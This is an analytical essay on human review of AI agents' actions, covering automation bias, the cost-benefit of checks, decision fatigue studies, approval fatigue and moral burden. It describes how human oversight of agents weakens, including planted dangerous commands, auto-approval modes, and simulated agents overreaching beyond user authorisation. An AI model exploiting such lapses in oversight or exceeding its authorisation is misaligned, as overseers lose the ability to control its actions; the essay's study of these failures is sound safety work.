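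Jovchevski and colleagues report a 7% rate of automation bias, which is the 38 harmful changes as a share of all 560 assisted estimates. This figure could mislead, because the AI was presumably right in many of those cases and could not have led anyone into error in them. It would be more useful to know how often the pathologists followed the AI when it was wrong. The 38 harmful changes against 29 helpful ones also don't show that following the AI was a bad policy, since a split that uneven could easily arise by chance.

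A 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and others tested whether people trust advice more when it is labelled as coming from an AI. Participants played a game in which they could cooperate with a partner whose earlier choices they had seen. Among those who thought the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice. When advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged cooperation, 44% did, while the same kind of advice from a human expert had no significant effect. The participants had not seen the AI build up a long record of success, so even a rested person can evidently show automation bias at once.

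Few of the paid testers in Anthropic's test refused the planted dangerous commands, which also fits the older findings. But every session contained one such command, so the test cannot separate the effect of rarity from that of haste or indifference. These newer experiments therefore support the older work on automation bias better than they support the 1993 result about complacency, which depended on changing the machine's reliability over time.

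After seeing an algorithm err, people often reject its advice even when it outperforms them, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. This may be why the students supervising simulated drones came to rely less on their error-prone software. A reviewer whose agent errs once in 2,000 actions has few chances to learn to rely on it less.

### What one check is worth

The reviewer checks 1,000 actions in two and a half shifts. If one action in 2,000 is bad, the chance that none of those 1,000 is bad is (1,999/2,000)^1,000, or about 61%.

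A clean run is weak evidence that the agent is safer than everyone feared. The chance of one would be 95% if the agent were ten times better, but a clean run is likely even if it isn't. An error rate of one in 2,000 begins to look implausible only after about 6,000 clean reviews in a row, or 15 shifts, because a run that long would happen less than 5% of the time at that rate. The reviewer must also have checked properly throughout, since someone who approves everything unread will see a perfect record until the damage surfaces.

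The expected benefit of a check is the chance that the action is bad, times the harm it would do, times the chance that the check catches it. Suppose that a serious error costs $10,000 on average and a check catches three-quarters of them. At one bad action in 2,000, a check is worth 1/2,000 × $10,000 × 0.75, or $3.75. If the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, 72 seconds of it cost $1.20, so the check pays for itself about three times over. As the agent improves, this changes quickly:

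| Share of actions that are seriously wrong | Expected benefit of one check | Harm per error at which a $1.20 check breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | $37.50 | $320 |
| 1 in 2,000 | $3.75 | $3,200 |
| 1 in 20,000 | $0.38 | $32,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | $0.04 | $320,000 |

If an error costs $10,000, checking stops being worth its cost when fewer than about one action in 6,250 is bad. The real benefit probably shrinks faster than the table shows, because the table assumes that the reviewer still catches 75% of bad actions. If the low-prevalence effect lowers that to 50% when one action in 20,000 is bad, the benefit of a check falls from 38 cents to 25 cents.

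When an agent improves enough, fewer bad actions can get through with no checking than got through before with careful checking. If one action in 2,000 is bad, the conscientious reviewer misses 11 of the 44 bad actions among the year's 88,000. If the rate falls to one in 20,000, there are about 4.4 bad actions, so a reviewer who reads nothing lets through fewer than half as many. Proper checking would reduce that to about one, at a cost of around $32,000 in the reviewer's time for each bad action prevented.

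### Whether checking less is a fault

These sums support an argument that people who check less are behaving sensibly and have done nothing wrong:

1. Time and attention spent on one check are not available for anything else.
2. A check is therefore worth making only if its expected benefit exceeds its cost.
3. As a system improves, the benefit falls while the cost stays about the same, so beyond some point checking is not worth it.
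4. A long run without errors is good evidence that the system has reached that point.
5. A person who responds correctly to good evidence is not at fault.
6. So a person who checks less after a long run without errors is not at fault.

The argument that people can reasonably check less when a system is almost always right has some merit. People rarely re-add a pocket calculator's figures, and the trade report on mammography describes the low-prevalence effect as "probably adaptive" in most circumstances. Complacency means checking less than the possible failures warrant, so if the argument holds, the reviewer isn't complacent. The dispute is over how much checking those failures warrant.

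The claim about long runs is too strong, since a thousand clean reviews are poor evidence. It's also doubtful that people check less because they have weighed likelihood against harm. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes an experiment that varied how often targets appeared and how much reward they carried. When the two conflicted, frequency influenced people's search more than reward did. Unequal rewards did improve detection of the rare targets, so people took some account of the stakes. But a reviewer with this tendency would probably neglect rare catastrophes more than weighing likelihood against harm would justify.

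The argument that skipping checks is rational is harder to defend when a miss harms other people. The reviewer makes the effort to check and faces the pressure from the queue, while customers bear most of the harm if their records disappear. Suppose a miss costs the reviewer the equivalent of $500 in embarrassment and lost prospects. The expected personal benefit of a check is then about 19 cents, well below its $1.20 cost, though the expected benefit to everyone is $3.75. Skipping the check may be rational for the reviewer, but it is hard to justify to the customer whose records were at risk. The argument can still hold if "benefit" includes preventing harm to others, but it then excuses far fewer skipped checks.

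Clustered errors cause a different problem, because they make the average error rate a bad guide to any particular action. Suppose half of the year's 44 bad actions occur in the 880 longest scripts, which make up 1% of the total, so one in 40 of those scripts is bad. Reading one for ten minutes costs $10 and has an expected benefit of $187.50. Among the other actions, about one in 4,000 is bad, and a check has an expected benefit of $1.89. A reviewer who relaxes evenly across the queue because it has been fine overall gives up the most valuable checks along with the least valuable ones. Errors can also cluster in time. If an overnight update makes the agent worse, a year of clean runs with the old version is no reason to relax. Participants in the 1993 experiment stayed alert when reliability changed every ten minutes, but a reviewer may get no sign that it has changed.

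The argument is weakest for a reviewer whose job is to check. The employer has already decided that the checks are worth paying for, and the reviewer's wage covers the 72 seconds. Other people also rely on the result. An engineer may skip a test because a person approved the script, but would have run the test if they had known that nobody read it. Approving actions unread while letting others believe that someone read them is wrong, even if the reviewer's calculation is correct. If the reviewer thinks the checks waste money, the honest course is to tell the employer, who may agree and have only a sample checked.

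But the employer can't ask for the impossible. In 2003, during the Iraq War, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Jovchevski and colleagues give this as an example of automation bias, but they also say that a person shows the bias only if they could realistically have found evidence against the system's output. Cummings notes that the operators had ten seconds to veto a launch, with confusing displays and too little training, so the Patriot case probably doesn't meet that condition. A reviewer who has 72 seconds for a script that takes ten minutes to read is in a similar position, and most of the blame for approving it unread belongs to whoever set the quota.

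### Deference and the duty to judge

Some people do check, see that something is wrong, and follow the machine anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call this strong automation bias. It involves what they call epistemic deference, which means treating another's judgement as more credible than one's own simply because of its source. They define weak automation bias as failing to consult easily available evidence, which they regard as negligence.

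Jovchevski and colleagues imagine a radiologist whose software classifies a lung nodule as benign. She sees that the nodule has irregular, spiky edges and knows that the patient smoked heavily, both of which are warning signs. She thinks it is probably not benign, but discharges the patient because she considers the software more reliable than her own judgement. The researchers argue that she has failed in a duty. Hospitals and armies keep a person in such decisions to weigh the reasons that apply to this patient or this target, and to justify the outcome to those it affects. The radiologist has replaced those reasons with a general one, that the software is usually right. If that were enough, there would be little point in having her there. The researchers consider an error made this way more troubling than the same error by a system with full authority to decide.

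Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that deferring to the system undermines the operator's own autonomy. In the clearest cases, she acts against what she believes. In others, she keeps trusting the system despite repeated mistakes, or no longer sees herself as entitled to decide. They concede that the first point applies only to people who are confident in their own assessment, and that a reasonable person may still trust a system after one error.

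One objection is that if the software is right more often than the radiologist when they disagree, the patient should want her to defer. Jovchevski and colleagues accept deference where a system clearly outperforms people on tasks they cannot verify. For harder cases, they give the example of a loan officer who hesitantly judges an applicant creditworthy, then accepts the software's high-risk label even though he knows it had too little data on people with irregular incomes. His lack of confidence does not excuse him, because he had a specific reason to distrust the software in this case. That seems right, but it doesn't settle what he should do when he has no such reason. The software's good track record is then evidence about the case in front of him, even if it is not the only evidence.

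People sometimes approve a system's output against their better judgement for reasons other than trust in the system. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which Canadian judges and lawyers doubted the reliability of risk-assessment software but preferred to use it because it reduced their own professional risk. Similarly, a reviewer who approves an odd-looking command to avoid annoying somebody does so without trusting the agent.

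This reviewer can reconcile the duty to judge with the agent's better record more easily than the radiologist's case suggests. Only about one in 28 of the conscientious reviewer's stops is justified, so when the two disagree, the reviewer should accept that the agent is almost always right. The reviewer can still refuse the command, because stopping is the better choice if a bad action does more than about $270 of harm, which is the cost of 27 groundless stops at $10 each.

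## Decision fatigue and the pace of approvals

The calculations so far treat the reviewer's first decision of the day and the 390th as equally good. From experience, many doctors and nurses would doubt that. Decision fatigue is the proposed tendency to make decisions that take less effort after having made many others. If it exists, a reviewer might question an odd-looking command at nine in the morning but approve the same command at five, because approving takes one click and refusing requires an explanation.

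Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, use almost the same definition, but they found that researchers define the term inconsistently. *Decision fatigue experience of front-line nurses*, for example, treats it as a state in which people are tired, think less clearly and control their emotions less well. That study is based on interviews with 14 nurses who worked in Jilin, China, during the COVID-19 epidemic. Interviews can establish how the nurses felt, but not whether their decisions got worse, because how people feel may not match how well they decide.

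### Separating decision fatigue from other causes

By five o'clock, a reviewer who started at nine has made nearly 400 decisions. The reviewer has also been awake for about ten hours, spent most of the day watching a screen, and seen almost nothing but harmless commands. The queue may also be long. Any of these could make someone careless, and a graph of errors against the time of day doesn't show which of them caused the errors.

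| | What brings it on | What should relieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision fatigue | Effortful decisions already made | A break from deciding |
| Sleepiness | Hours awake, poor sleep, night work | Sleep |
| Momentary cognitive load | Everything the person has to juggle right now | A shorter queue, within minutes |
| Vigilance decrement | Time spent watching, even with nothing to decide | A break or an interruption |
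| Habituation | A similar prompt that keeps proving harmless | A prompt that looks different |

Despite its name, approval fatigue is closer to habituation than to tiredness. Habituation is the fading of a response to something that keeps happening without consequence. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on browser warnings, which found that repeated exposure can reduce attention in this way. A reviewer who is wide awake may still approve prompts without reading them, even the first one on Monday morning.

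An employer could separate these causes with an experiment. It would randomly assign reviewers who got up at the same time to spend the morning making hard decisions, making easy ones, or watching a queue without deciding anything. At noon, without a break, they would all review the same commands, including some known bad ones placed at random points. If decision fatigue is real, the people who had made hard decisions should miss the most bad commands. If all three groups do equally badly, and worse than colleagues who spent the morning away from the screen, time on watch is the better explanation. Changing the look of the prompt halfway through would test for habituation, since a new design should revive attention to a familiar request but do little for fatigue. Varying the length of the queue would test for momentary load.

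### The parole board

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from a court. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, analysed 1,112 parole rulings by eight Israeli judges, who took two food breaks a day. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of each session to nearly zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. The researchers suggested that judges who have made many rulings fall back on the easy option of leaving the prisoner where he is.

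This interpretation holds only if cases late in a session resemble those early in it. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) replied that they don't. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners won about 15% of their cases, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer, so even a board that never tired would seem to get harsher as the session went on. But a fall from 35% to 15% is much smaller than a fall from 65% to nearly zero, and Danziger and his colleagues answered that the pattern persisted when they accounted for legal representation.

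Andreas Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, raised a harder objection. Favourable rulings took longer than refusals, so if judges avoid starting a long case shortly before a break, the last cases before it will mostly be quick refusals, even if the judges aren't tired. His simulations showed that this kind of planning could produce a good part of the decline in favourable rulings.

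*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that critics have mostly argued that the effect is smaller than it looked, not that it is absent. It mentions an unpublished replication that found a weaker effect, and later studies of courts with conflicting results. The order of cases can also mislead anyone who studies reviewers of machine output. A reviewer who clears the short, routine commands first and leaves the long scripts until the evening will appear to get worse during the day only because the hard cases come last.

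### Ego depletion

The parole study fitted ego depletion, a theory popular at the time, which holds that self-control and making choices draw on the same limited store of mental energy. A 2010 review of 198 experiments found an average depletion effect of d = 0.62. This is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, not the d′ of signal detection.

Small studies with striking results are more likely to be published, so psychologists ran larger tests and fixed their analyses in advance. In a 2016 test, 23 laboratories gave 2,141 people either a demanding task or an easier version of it, then measured their self-control on another task. The effect was d = 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Kathleen Vohs, who had helped develop the theory, led another test in 2021 with 36 laboratories and 3,531 people, which found d = 0.06. With an effect of that size,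 a randomly chosen person from the group given the demanding task would do worse than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if the task had no effect.

These tests used brief laboratory tasks, so they don't show what eight hours of reviewing might do. But they remove the best-known reason to expect a modest number of decisions to drain people.

Andersson and colleagues derive decision fatigue from a different theory, rational inattention, which comes from economics and doesn't require a store of energy that runs out. Information improves a decision but takes effort to gather and process. Tiredness makes this harder, so tired people gather less information and rely more on what they already believed. A reviewer already believes that the next command is harmless, so the theory predicts more approvals late in the shift.

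### Healthcare studies that disagree

Maier and colleagues searched eight databases for studies of decision fatigue in healthcare. Of 14,740 records, 82 met their criteria, and 72 of those were quantitative. The studies covered diagnoses, test orders, prescriptions and treatment. Researchers reported a significant effect in 45% of the cases where they had tested for decision fatigue.

A count of positive results, such as this 45%, is weak evidence for or against decision fatigue, because researchers in this field can choose what counts as fatigue (the time of day, the number of patients seen, the hours since a break) and what counts as its effect. If decision fatigue didn't exist and every researcher ran one planned test, only about 5% of tests should come out significant by chance. But someone who tries ten independent combinations when there is nothing to find has a 1 − 0.95^10 chance,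 or about 40%, of getting at least one significant result. Real combinations overlap, so the true chance would be lower.

Researchers have also interpreted changes in opposite directions as decision fatigue, such as more antibiotic prescriptions and fewer recommendations for surgery later in the day. Either can be described as the easy option after the fact. Andersson and colleagues criticise the whole field for this, and the criticism applies to earlier work by one of their own team, Emil Persson. He reported that surgeons at an orthopaedic clinic scheduled about 40% of their first patients for an operation and only about 20% of their last.

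### The Swedish triage nurses

Andersson and colleagues designed their study to remove this freedom. They used records from 1177, the Swedish telephone line where specialist nurses advise callers and rate how urgently each one needs to see someone, on a five-level scale from "wait" to "immediately". They first explored a separate set of 203,100 judgements to find fair comparisons, then fixed their hypotheses and rules. A journal accepted the plan before they had access to the new data, which covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses.

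The researchers predicted that tired nurses would more often give the rating they usually give for that type of complaint. They also predicted that tired nurses would give higher ratings on average, because sending someone to a doctor is a safe choice when the nurse hasn't asked enough questions to rule out a serious problem.

Morning and afternoon shifts overlap in the early afternoon, and the system passes incoming calls to whichever nurse is free. On average, the morning nurses had been at work for 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had been at work for just over half an hour and taken about four. Both groups took calls from the same pool of patients in the same half-hours, so the mix of patients couldn't explain a difference in their ratings. The other comparison was between at least five calls in quick succession before a break of 8 to 40 minutes and at least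 five calls after it.

| | Odds of giving one's usual rating (1 = no difference) | Urgency rating, as Cohen's d (0 = no difference) |
|---|---|---|
| End of morning shift, compared with start of afternoon shift | 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 0.05 (−0.002 to 0.10) |
| Before a break, compared with after it | 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the model is right. All four include the value for no difference, and both results for breaks are in the opposite direction from what decision fatigue would produce. These comparisons used far fewer calls than the headline total, with 9,648 for the overlapping shifts, 4,940 around breaks, and fewer still for some tests.

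In the large data set, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at around six in the evening and 21.1% at around midnight. This looks like decision fatigue, but the rise alone isn't enough to show it, because different complaints come in at different hours, as Andersson and colleagues show, and clinics close in the evening.

Andersson and colleagues overstate their case when they say that their data are at least 22 times more likely if fatigue has no effect than if it has the predicted one. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, depends on the effect sizes assumed under the alternative hypothesis. Their model assumes effects with a standard deviation of ten points on an urgency scale that runs only from 0 to 4, so most of the effects it allows for are impossible. The ratio will then favour "no effect" even when a small effect is real. A rough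 recalculation for urgency in the overlapping shifts, assuming effects of around d = 0.2, gives a ratio of about 1.4 in favour of an effect, which is no real evidence either way.

The intervals are a better guide. Andersson and colleagues set out to detect an effect of about d = 0.2, half as large as the one among the surgeons. Their results rule out an effect of that size for urgency ratings, but not one a quarter as large.

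They also measured the nurses' ratings rather than their mistakes. If tired nurses had overrated some callers and underrated as many others, the average would have stayed the same. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, Julia Allan and Mona Maier, who also wrote the systematic review, objected that an afternoon nurse could be hours into a shift and still count as fresh, though the averages suggest that this was rare. Allan and Maier also warned that some of the "breaks", which the researchers inferred from gaps between calls, might have been paperwork. That problem remains, and it could hide a benefit of resting.

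### From nurses to reviewers

The triage result partly applies to reviewers of machine output, because both jobs consist of repetitive, skilled decisions about cases that arrive in no particular order. The morning nurses had probably been awake longer than the afternoon nurses and had made more decisions. The lack of a difference between the groups therefore counts against an effect of either sleepiness or decision fatigue, unless two effects cancelled out. A difference would have been hard to interpret, since either could have caused it.

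However, the nurses handled about 21 calls in a typical shift, while the reviewer handles 400 actions. The nurses had nearly five minutes between calls on average, including time to write up the case. They could also question callers, and software guided them through the symptoms. About one in six rated calls got the highest urgency rating, so serious cases were routine for the nurses, while the reviewer sees a bad action about once a week.

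Employers therefore have reason to doubt that six hours of making decisions is enough in itself to make reviewers much worse. The study does not rule out habituation, however, because a nurse who hears a serious case every hour or two has little chance to start expecting that no case will be serious.

### Busy moments in an emergency department

Hours at work and current workload are easy to confuse because people often get busier as the day goes on. Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Thinking versus Doing*, using two years of records from a San Francisco emergency department. They estimated how demanding each patient would be from what the hospital knew on arrival, such as the main complaint and vital signs. They defined a doctor's cognitive load as the total of these estimates for the other patients the doctor had been treating in the previous 90 minutes. They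 then compared each doctor with the same doctor at other times, holding constant the hour of the day and the time into the shift.

Doctors ordered 9% more diagnostic tests in their first set of orders when load was in its top fifth than when it was in its bottom fifth. They ordered 19% more of the 25 most common tests and 16% fewer of the rarer ones, which are often more targeted. Handel and colleagues conclude that busy doctors do more and think less. Load didn't change how many medicines doctors ordered, which supports the conclusion because Handel and colleagues regard medicine orders as more standardised and less dependent on thought.

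Doctors were also 28% more likely to admit a patient to hospital when their load was in its top tenth than when it was in its bottom tenth. A doctor who admits 20 of every 100 patients at the quietest times would admit about 26 at the busiest. The extra patients were healthier than those whom doctors usually admit. This result needs more caution than the one about tests because it uses the highest load at any point in the patient's stay. Admitted patients may stay in the department longer, which gives the load more time to peak and could inflate the figure.

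The study is a working paper from one hospital, but it found changes within a single shift where the Swedish study found none. The obvious difference is that it measured what people were dealing with at that moment. A manager who wants careful reviews may learn more from the current length of the queue than from the number of decisions a reviewer has made that day.

The direction of the change matters too. An overloaded doctor admits the patient, which is expensive but safe. The easiest option for an overloaded reviewer is to approve, and that is the option that lets the harm through. (Whether tiredness also changes how people weigh right and wrong is a separate question.)

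### Twelve seconds per review

Even a rested, undistracted reviewer needs time to read. If the agent's output grows sixfold and the employer doesn't hire more reviewers, someone who usually reviews 400 actions a shift will have to review 2,400, with 12 seconds for each instead of 72.

Suppose the chance of catching a bad action in t seconds is 1 − e^(−t/30), an assumed curve chosen because extra seconds usually help less and less. The chance is then 91% at 72 seconds and 33% at 12 seconds. A reviewer who spends 12 seconds on each of the 2,400 actions would catch about a third of the bad ones from the first hour to the last, even without fatigue.

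Suppose that someone can rank the actions by risk, and that the riskiest 400 contain eight of every ten bad ones. A reviewer who spends 72 seconds on each of those 400 and ignores the rest catches about 7.3 of every ten bad actions. On this curve, no other way of dividing the eight hours between the two groups catches more, because even the last second spent on a risky action adds more to the expected catch than the first second spent on one of the others.

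Selective review catches more bad actions than hurried review as long as the chosen 400 include more than about 36% of the bad actions, so the ranking doesn't have to be very good. A random 400 would include about 17%, and reviewing them carefully would catch only 1.5 of ten bad actions. If the only aim is to stop bad actions on the spot, reviewing a random sample slowly is worse than rushing through everything.

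These results depend heavily on the shape of the curve:

| Assumption | Caught in 12 seconds | Caught in 72 seconds | Reviewing all 2,400 catches | Reviewing the riskiest 400 catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The curve above | 33% | 91% | 3.3 of ten | 7.3 of ten |
| Bad actions stand out (5 replaces 30 in the formula) | 91% | nearly 100% | 9.1 of ten | 8.0 of ten |
| The first ten seconds go on working out what the command is for | 6% | 87% | 0.6 of ten | 7.0 of ten |

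Reviewing every action is the better policy if bad actions stand out at a glance. But if the reviewer needs ten seconds to recall what the agent was doing, a 12-second review leaves only two seconds to judge the action. Employers could find out which case applies to them by planting known bad actions and varying the time reviewers have to catch them.

The results for English mammography specialists are a reason to be cautious about the first row. The specialists sped up over a session, but their detection rate held steady, whereas the curve predicts a fall from 92% to 84%. They may have saved the time on easy cases, or the extra seconds may not have been helping. People who choose which cases to hurry may lose much less accuracy than people who have to hurry every case to meet a quota.

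### Approval fatigue among users of AI agents

Companies that make AI agents treat approval fatigue as an established fact. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. In responses to a US government consultation on the security of AI agents, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both called approval fatigue a core vulnerability. Microsoft argued that only uncertain or high-impact actions should go to a person. These companies know their products' users well, but they also benefit if customers agree to be asked for approval less often, and their statements to the government aren't measurements of approval fatigue.

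In Anthropic's test with planted commands, testers refused 13.6% of the commands overall. According to the website Hyrax, their refusal rate fell from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check that Anthropic tested alongside them blocked 89%, and its rate stayed flat.

The refusal rate fell steeply as the number of prompts in a session grew, but this decline explains few of the misses. If testers had kept refusing 17% of dangerous commands throughout, they would have stopped about 179 of the 1,053 instead of 143, and would still have approved about 874. Many testers may never have read the prompts closely, or may not have recognised the danger when they did.

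The decline itself may be partly a selection effect. Fast clickers get through more prompts than careful readers, so the sessions that reach 50 prompts may include more careless people. If the decline is real, habituation explains it better than exhaustion does, because 50 prompts at ten seconds each take just over eight minutes.

Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, and takes the contrast with their 97% approval rate for prompts as a sign that they read plans more carefully. That may be right, but users can also reject a plan because it solves the wrong problem or uses a method they dislike. A prompt to run a routine test gives them little to disagree with, so the two rates would differ even among users who read every word.

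People do better in some experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had participants supervise a simulated day of an agent's work, in which some actions overreached by going beyond what the user had authorised. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 96 of 238 overreaching ones (40%). Another group wrote rules in advance, and the software asked them only about some actions. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, but the rules had already filtered the actions, so the higher rate doesn't show that writing rules makes people careless.

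The 60% in Yan's experiment and the 13.6% in Anthropic's can't both describe how well people review agents in general. Overreach was much more common in Yan's experiment, with seven cases for each participant who decided on every action. The difference between the figures fits the low-prevalence effect, although the tasks and the commands also differed. Neither figure is much help in predicting how well a reviewer would do who sees one bad action a week.

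### People who switch the prompts off

Some users avoid the prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about AI agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent had automatic approval, sometimes because the user had turned on "YOLO mode" ("you only live once"), which allows every action without asking. The paper attributes this to decision fatigue, since users would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

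That uses the term "decision fatigue" loosely, because someone who switches the prompts off before starting work hasn't made any decisions that day. The prompts may annoy them, or they may have judged the risk worth taking. The count also comes from reports of trouble, and users who had no trouble had little reason to write in, so it can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

In 31 of the reports, the prompt gave the user too little information. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code is in the script run. A well-rested reviewer with plenty of time would do no better unless they opened the script. Blaming fatigue for such approvals would lead an employer to offer breaks when the reviewers need more information.

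Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software professionals and surveyed 115. Participants said they look harder at actions that are risky or outside the task, and that trust and time pressure affect how closely they check. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a sign of what users want, since users may approve out of fatigue. The advice is sensible, but the study relies on self-reports, and it cites an eye-tracking study of code review that found a gap between what reviewers intended and how they behaved.

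### Surveys of mental fatigue

In the Boston Consulting Group survey that Hallsworth cites, about 14% of the workers who used AI said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing it too much (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, 2026). This group reported 33% more decision fatigue than other workers, according to Allwork.Space's *Heavy AI Use Is Causing “Brain Fry” Among Workers, Study Finds* (2026).

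People who say yes to one question about being tired tend to say yes to the next, so the 33% may reflect little more than this tendency. The survey didn't observe anyone's decisions. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that people who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk, and that many of them were enthusiasts whom colleagues saw as high performers. These enthusiasts may take on more work of every kind, so their fatigue might not come from oversight.

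In a survey reported by Fortune (2026), work that needed more oversight was associated with 14% more mental effort and 19% more information overload. The example given of high oversight is reading and interpreting text written by a language model, and the example of low oversight is letting an agent do administrative tasks. The survey is therefore more relevant to the afternoon of reviewing long scripts than to the morning of routine approvals. It is reasonable evidence that checking AI output tires people, but weak evidence about whether they approve things they shouldn't.

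Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more broadly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI systems wears down the abilities that oversight requires, so that "oversight degrades the overseer." They cite earlier research on automation, developers' reports of how dull their work has become, and studies of people who think less critically when AI does the thinking. Much of that research concerns people who use AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, and who may lose skills for lack of practice. A reviewer who still writes scripts in the afternoons may keep those skills. To test the claim, researchers would have to follow the same overseers for months and plant errors throughout. Anthropic's comparison covers a single session and Yan's experiment a single simulated day, so neither can show whether people get worse at catching bad commands over months or years.

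## How moral burden differs from cognitive load

A reviewer may find the work hard because the scripts are long, or because one wrong approval could erase thousands of customers' records. People call both problems stress. An employer who wants to help needs to know which problem the reviewer has, because shortening the scripts wouldn't reduce the number of records at risk.

Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on attention and working memory (the small amount of information a person can keep in mind and use at once) while someone is doing it. Moral burden is the weight of being answerable, to oneself and others, for harm that one's action or inaction may cause. Cognitive load is a standard term in psychology, but people use "moral burden" more loosely, so the definition of moral burden given here is a working one.

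### Measuring load

Researchers can measure cognitive load by asking people how demanding a task was. In NASA's Task Load Index, a widely used questionnaire, people rate the task on six scales, including mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. Researchers can also add a second task, such as remembering a string of digits, and see how much worse people do on that second task. In their study of emergency doctors, Handel and colleagues instead calculated load from the other patients each doctor was treating.

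Questionnaire scores can mix moral burden with cognitive load. Someone who has just pressed a button that could kill may report a lot of effort and frustration, even though pressing it took almost no memory or attention.

Experimenters also raise load on purpose. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, describes studies in which people memorise a complicated pattern of dots, or listen to a list of numbers and count the primes, while they answer questions about something else. A comparison group gets an easier version or no extra task. In studies of fatigue, people do the demanding task first and answer the questions afterwards. Fatigue, unlike load, may therefore remain after the task is over.

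### Responsibility, the feeling of it, and distress

Moral burden has three parts that people easily confuse. The first is the responsibility a person actually has, which depends on what they could have known, whether they had the power and time to prevent the harm, and what they had agreed to do. Because no questionnaire can measure this, courts, employers and colleagues have to work it out by argument, and they may get it wrong.

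Felt responsibility is how answerable a person considers themselves for an outcome, and researchers measure it by asking for a rating. Distress is the guilt, dread or unease that may follow, and researchers also usually measure it by asking people.

Being responsible, feeling responsible and being distressed can each occur without the others. A reviewer who approves a harmful command without reading it is responsible for it but may feel nothing, especially if nobody traces the damage back to the approval. When a train hits someone who stepped onto the track too late for it to stop, the driver is not at fault but may feel responsible and sleep badly for months. A surgeon may accept full responsibility for a risky operation and stay calm throughout.

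Whether a heavy load reduces a person's responsibility is a moral question, but there is some evidence on how people answer it. In-Mind's *No Excuses! Lay Judges Reject Exhaustion*, a magazine article about psychological research, reports studies in which ordinary people rated the morality of someone who was either tired or fresh and either helped another person or didn't. Their ratings depended heavily on whether the person had helped (average partial eta-squared 0.72) and hardly at all on tiredness (0.01).

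That suggests a reviewer will get little sympathy for saying "I was tired". An impossible quota is a much better excuse, because the reviewer couldn't have checked properly even when fresh.

### Whether they are really two things

Cognitive load depends on what a task demands, such as how much a person has to read, remember and compare, and how quickly. Moral burden depends on what could happen to other people and on the person's own part in it. Either can change while the other stays the same.

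A hard sudoku can fill a person's working memory, but nobody is hurt if they get it wrong. A prison employee whose only task was to press a button at noon to carry out an execution would have nothing to work out or remember, and someone else would have made the decision. Many people would refuse this job even though its cognitive load is close to zero.

Those two tasks differ in many ways besides their stakes, so a fairer test keeps the task the same. Suppose a volunteer tags vehicles in drone footage and believes it is a game. Halfway through, the experimenter tells her that the footage is live and that a missile may hit any vehicle she tags. The images, the keys and the pace haven't changed, but she now has reason to think a mistake could kill someone.

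She will probably look harder at each vehicle from then on, and a questionnaire would record more effort, which is a fair challenge to the claim that load stays the same. But the task demands no more than before, and she is choosing to give it more effort. She could have looked just as hard during the game, and a volunteer who didn't care about the people in the vehicles could carry on as before.

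The experimenter might also have been lying. Felt responsibility follows a person's beliefs, even when they are false. In Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game*, a boy commands a fleet in what he believes is a simulation, then learns that the battles were real and that he has wiped out an alien species. His cognitive load was the same all along, but he felt responsible only when he found out. What he is actually responsible for depends on what he could have known.

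The same separation is possible in the reviewer's queue:

| | Test environment with nothing to lose | Live customer database |
|---|---|---|
| One-line command that deletes a folder | Low load, little burden | Low load, heavy burden |
| Long script in unfamiliar code | High load, little burden | High load, heavy burden |

Load and burden are distinct, but they may still be correlated. For example, companies may give their most careful reviewers both the hardest scripts and the most valuable databases. A survey of the companies' reviewers would then find that load and burden rise together, even if neither affects the other.

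### What relieves each of them

If load and burden are different, the same remedy should affect them differently. The comparison below follows mostly from the definitions, and an employer would still have to test it:

| | Load | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | Stops while the person rests | Stakes and past approvals stay the same |
| A simpler task | Falls | Stakes stay the same, and a miss becomes harder to excuse |
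| Shared authority | May rise, because two people have to agree | Neither person can cause the harm alone, and each may feel less responsible |
| Forgiveness | No effect | Guilt may ease, but the facts about who did what don't change |

The EU's AI Act requires two people to confirm some biometric matches separately. If both confirm a match carelessly, each may be fully responsible, rather than half responsible, because either could have stopped it. A manager can promise not to punish a reviewer for an honest mistake that loses customers' records, but can't forgive it on the customers' behalf.

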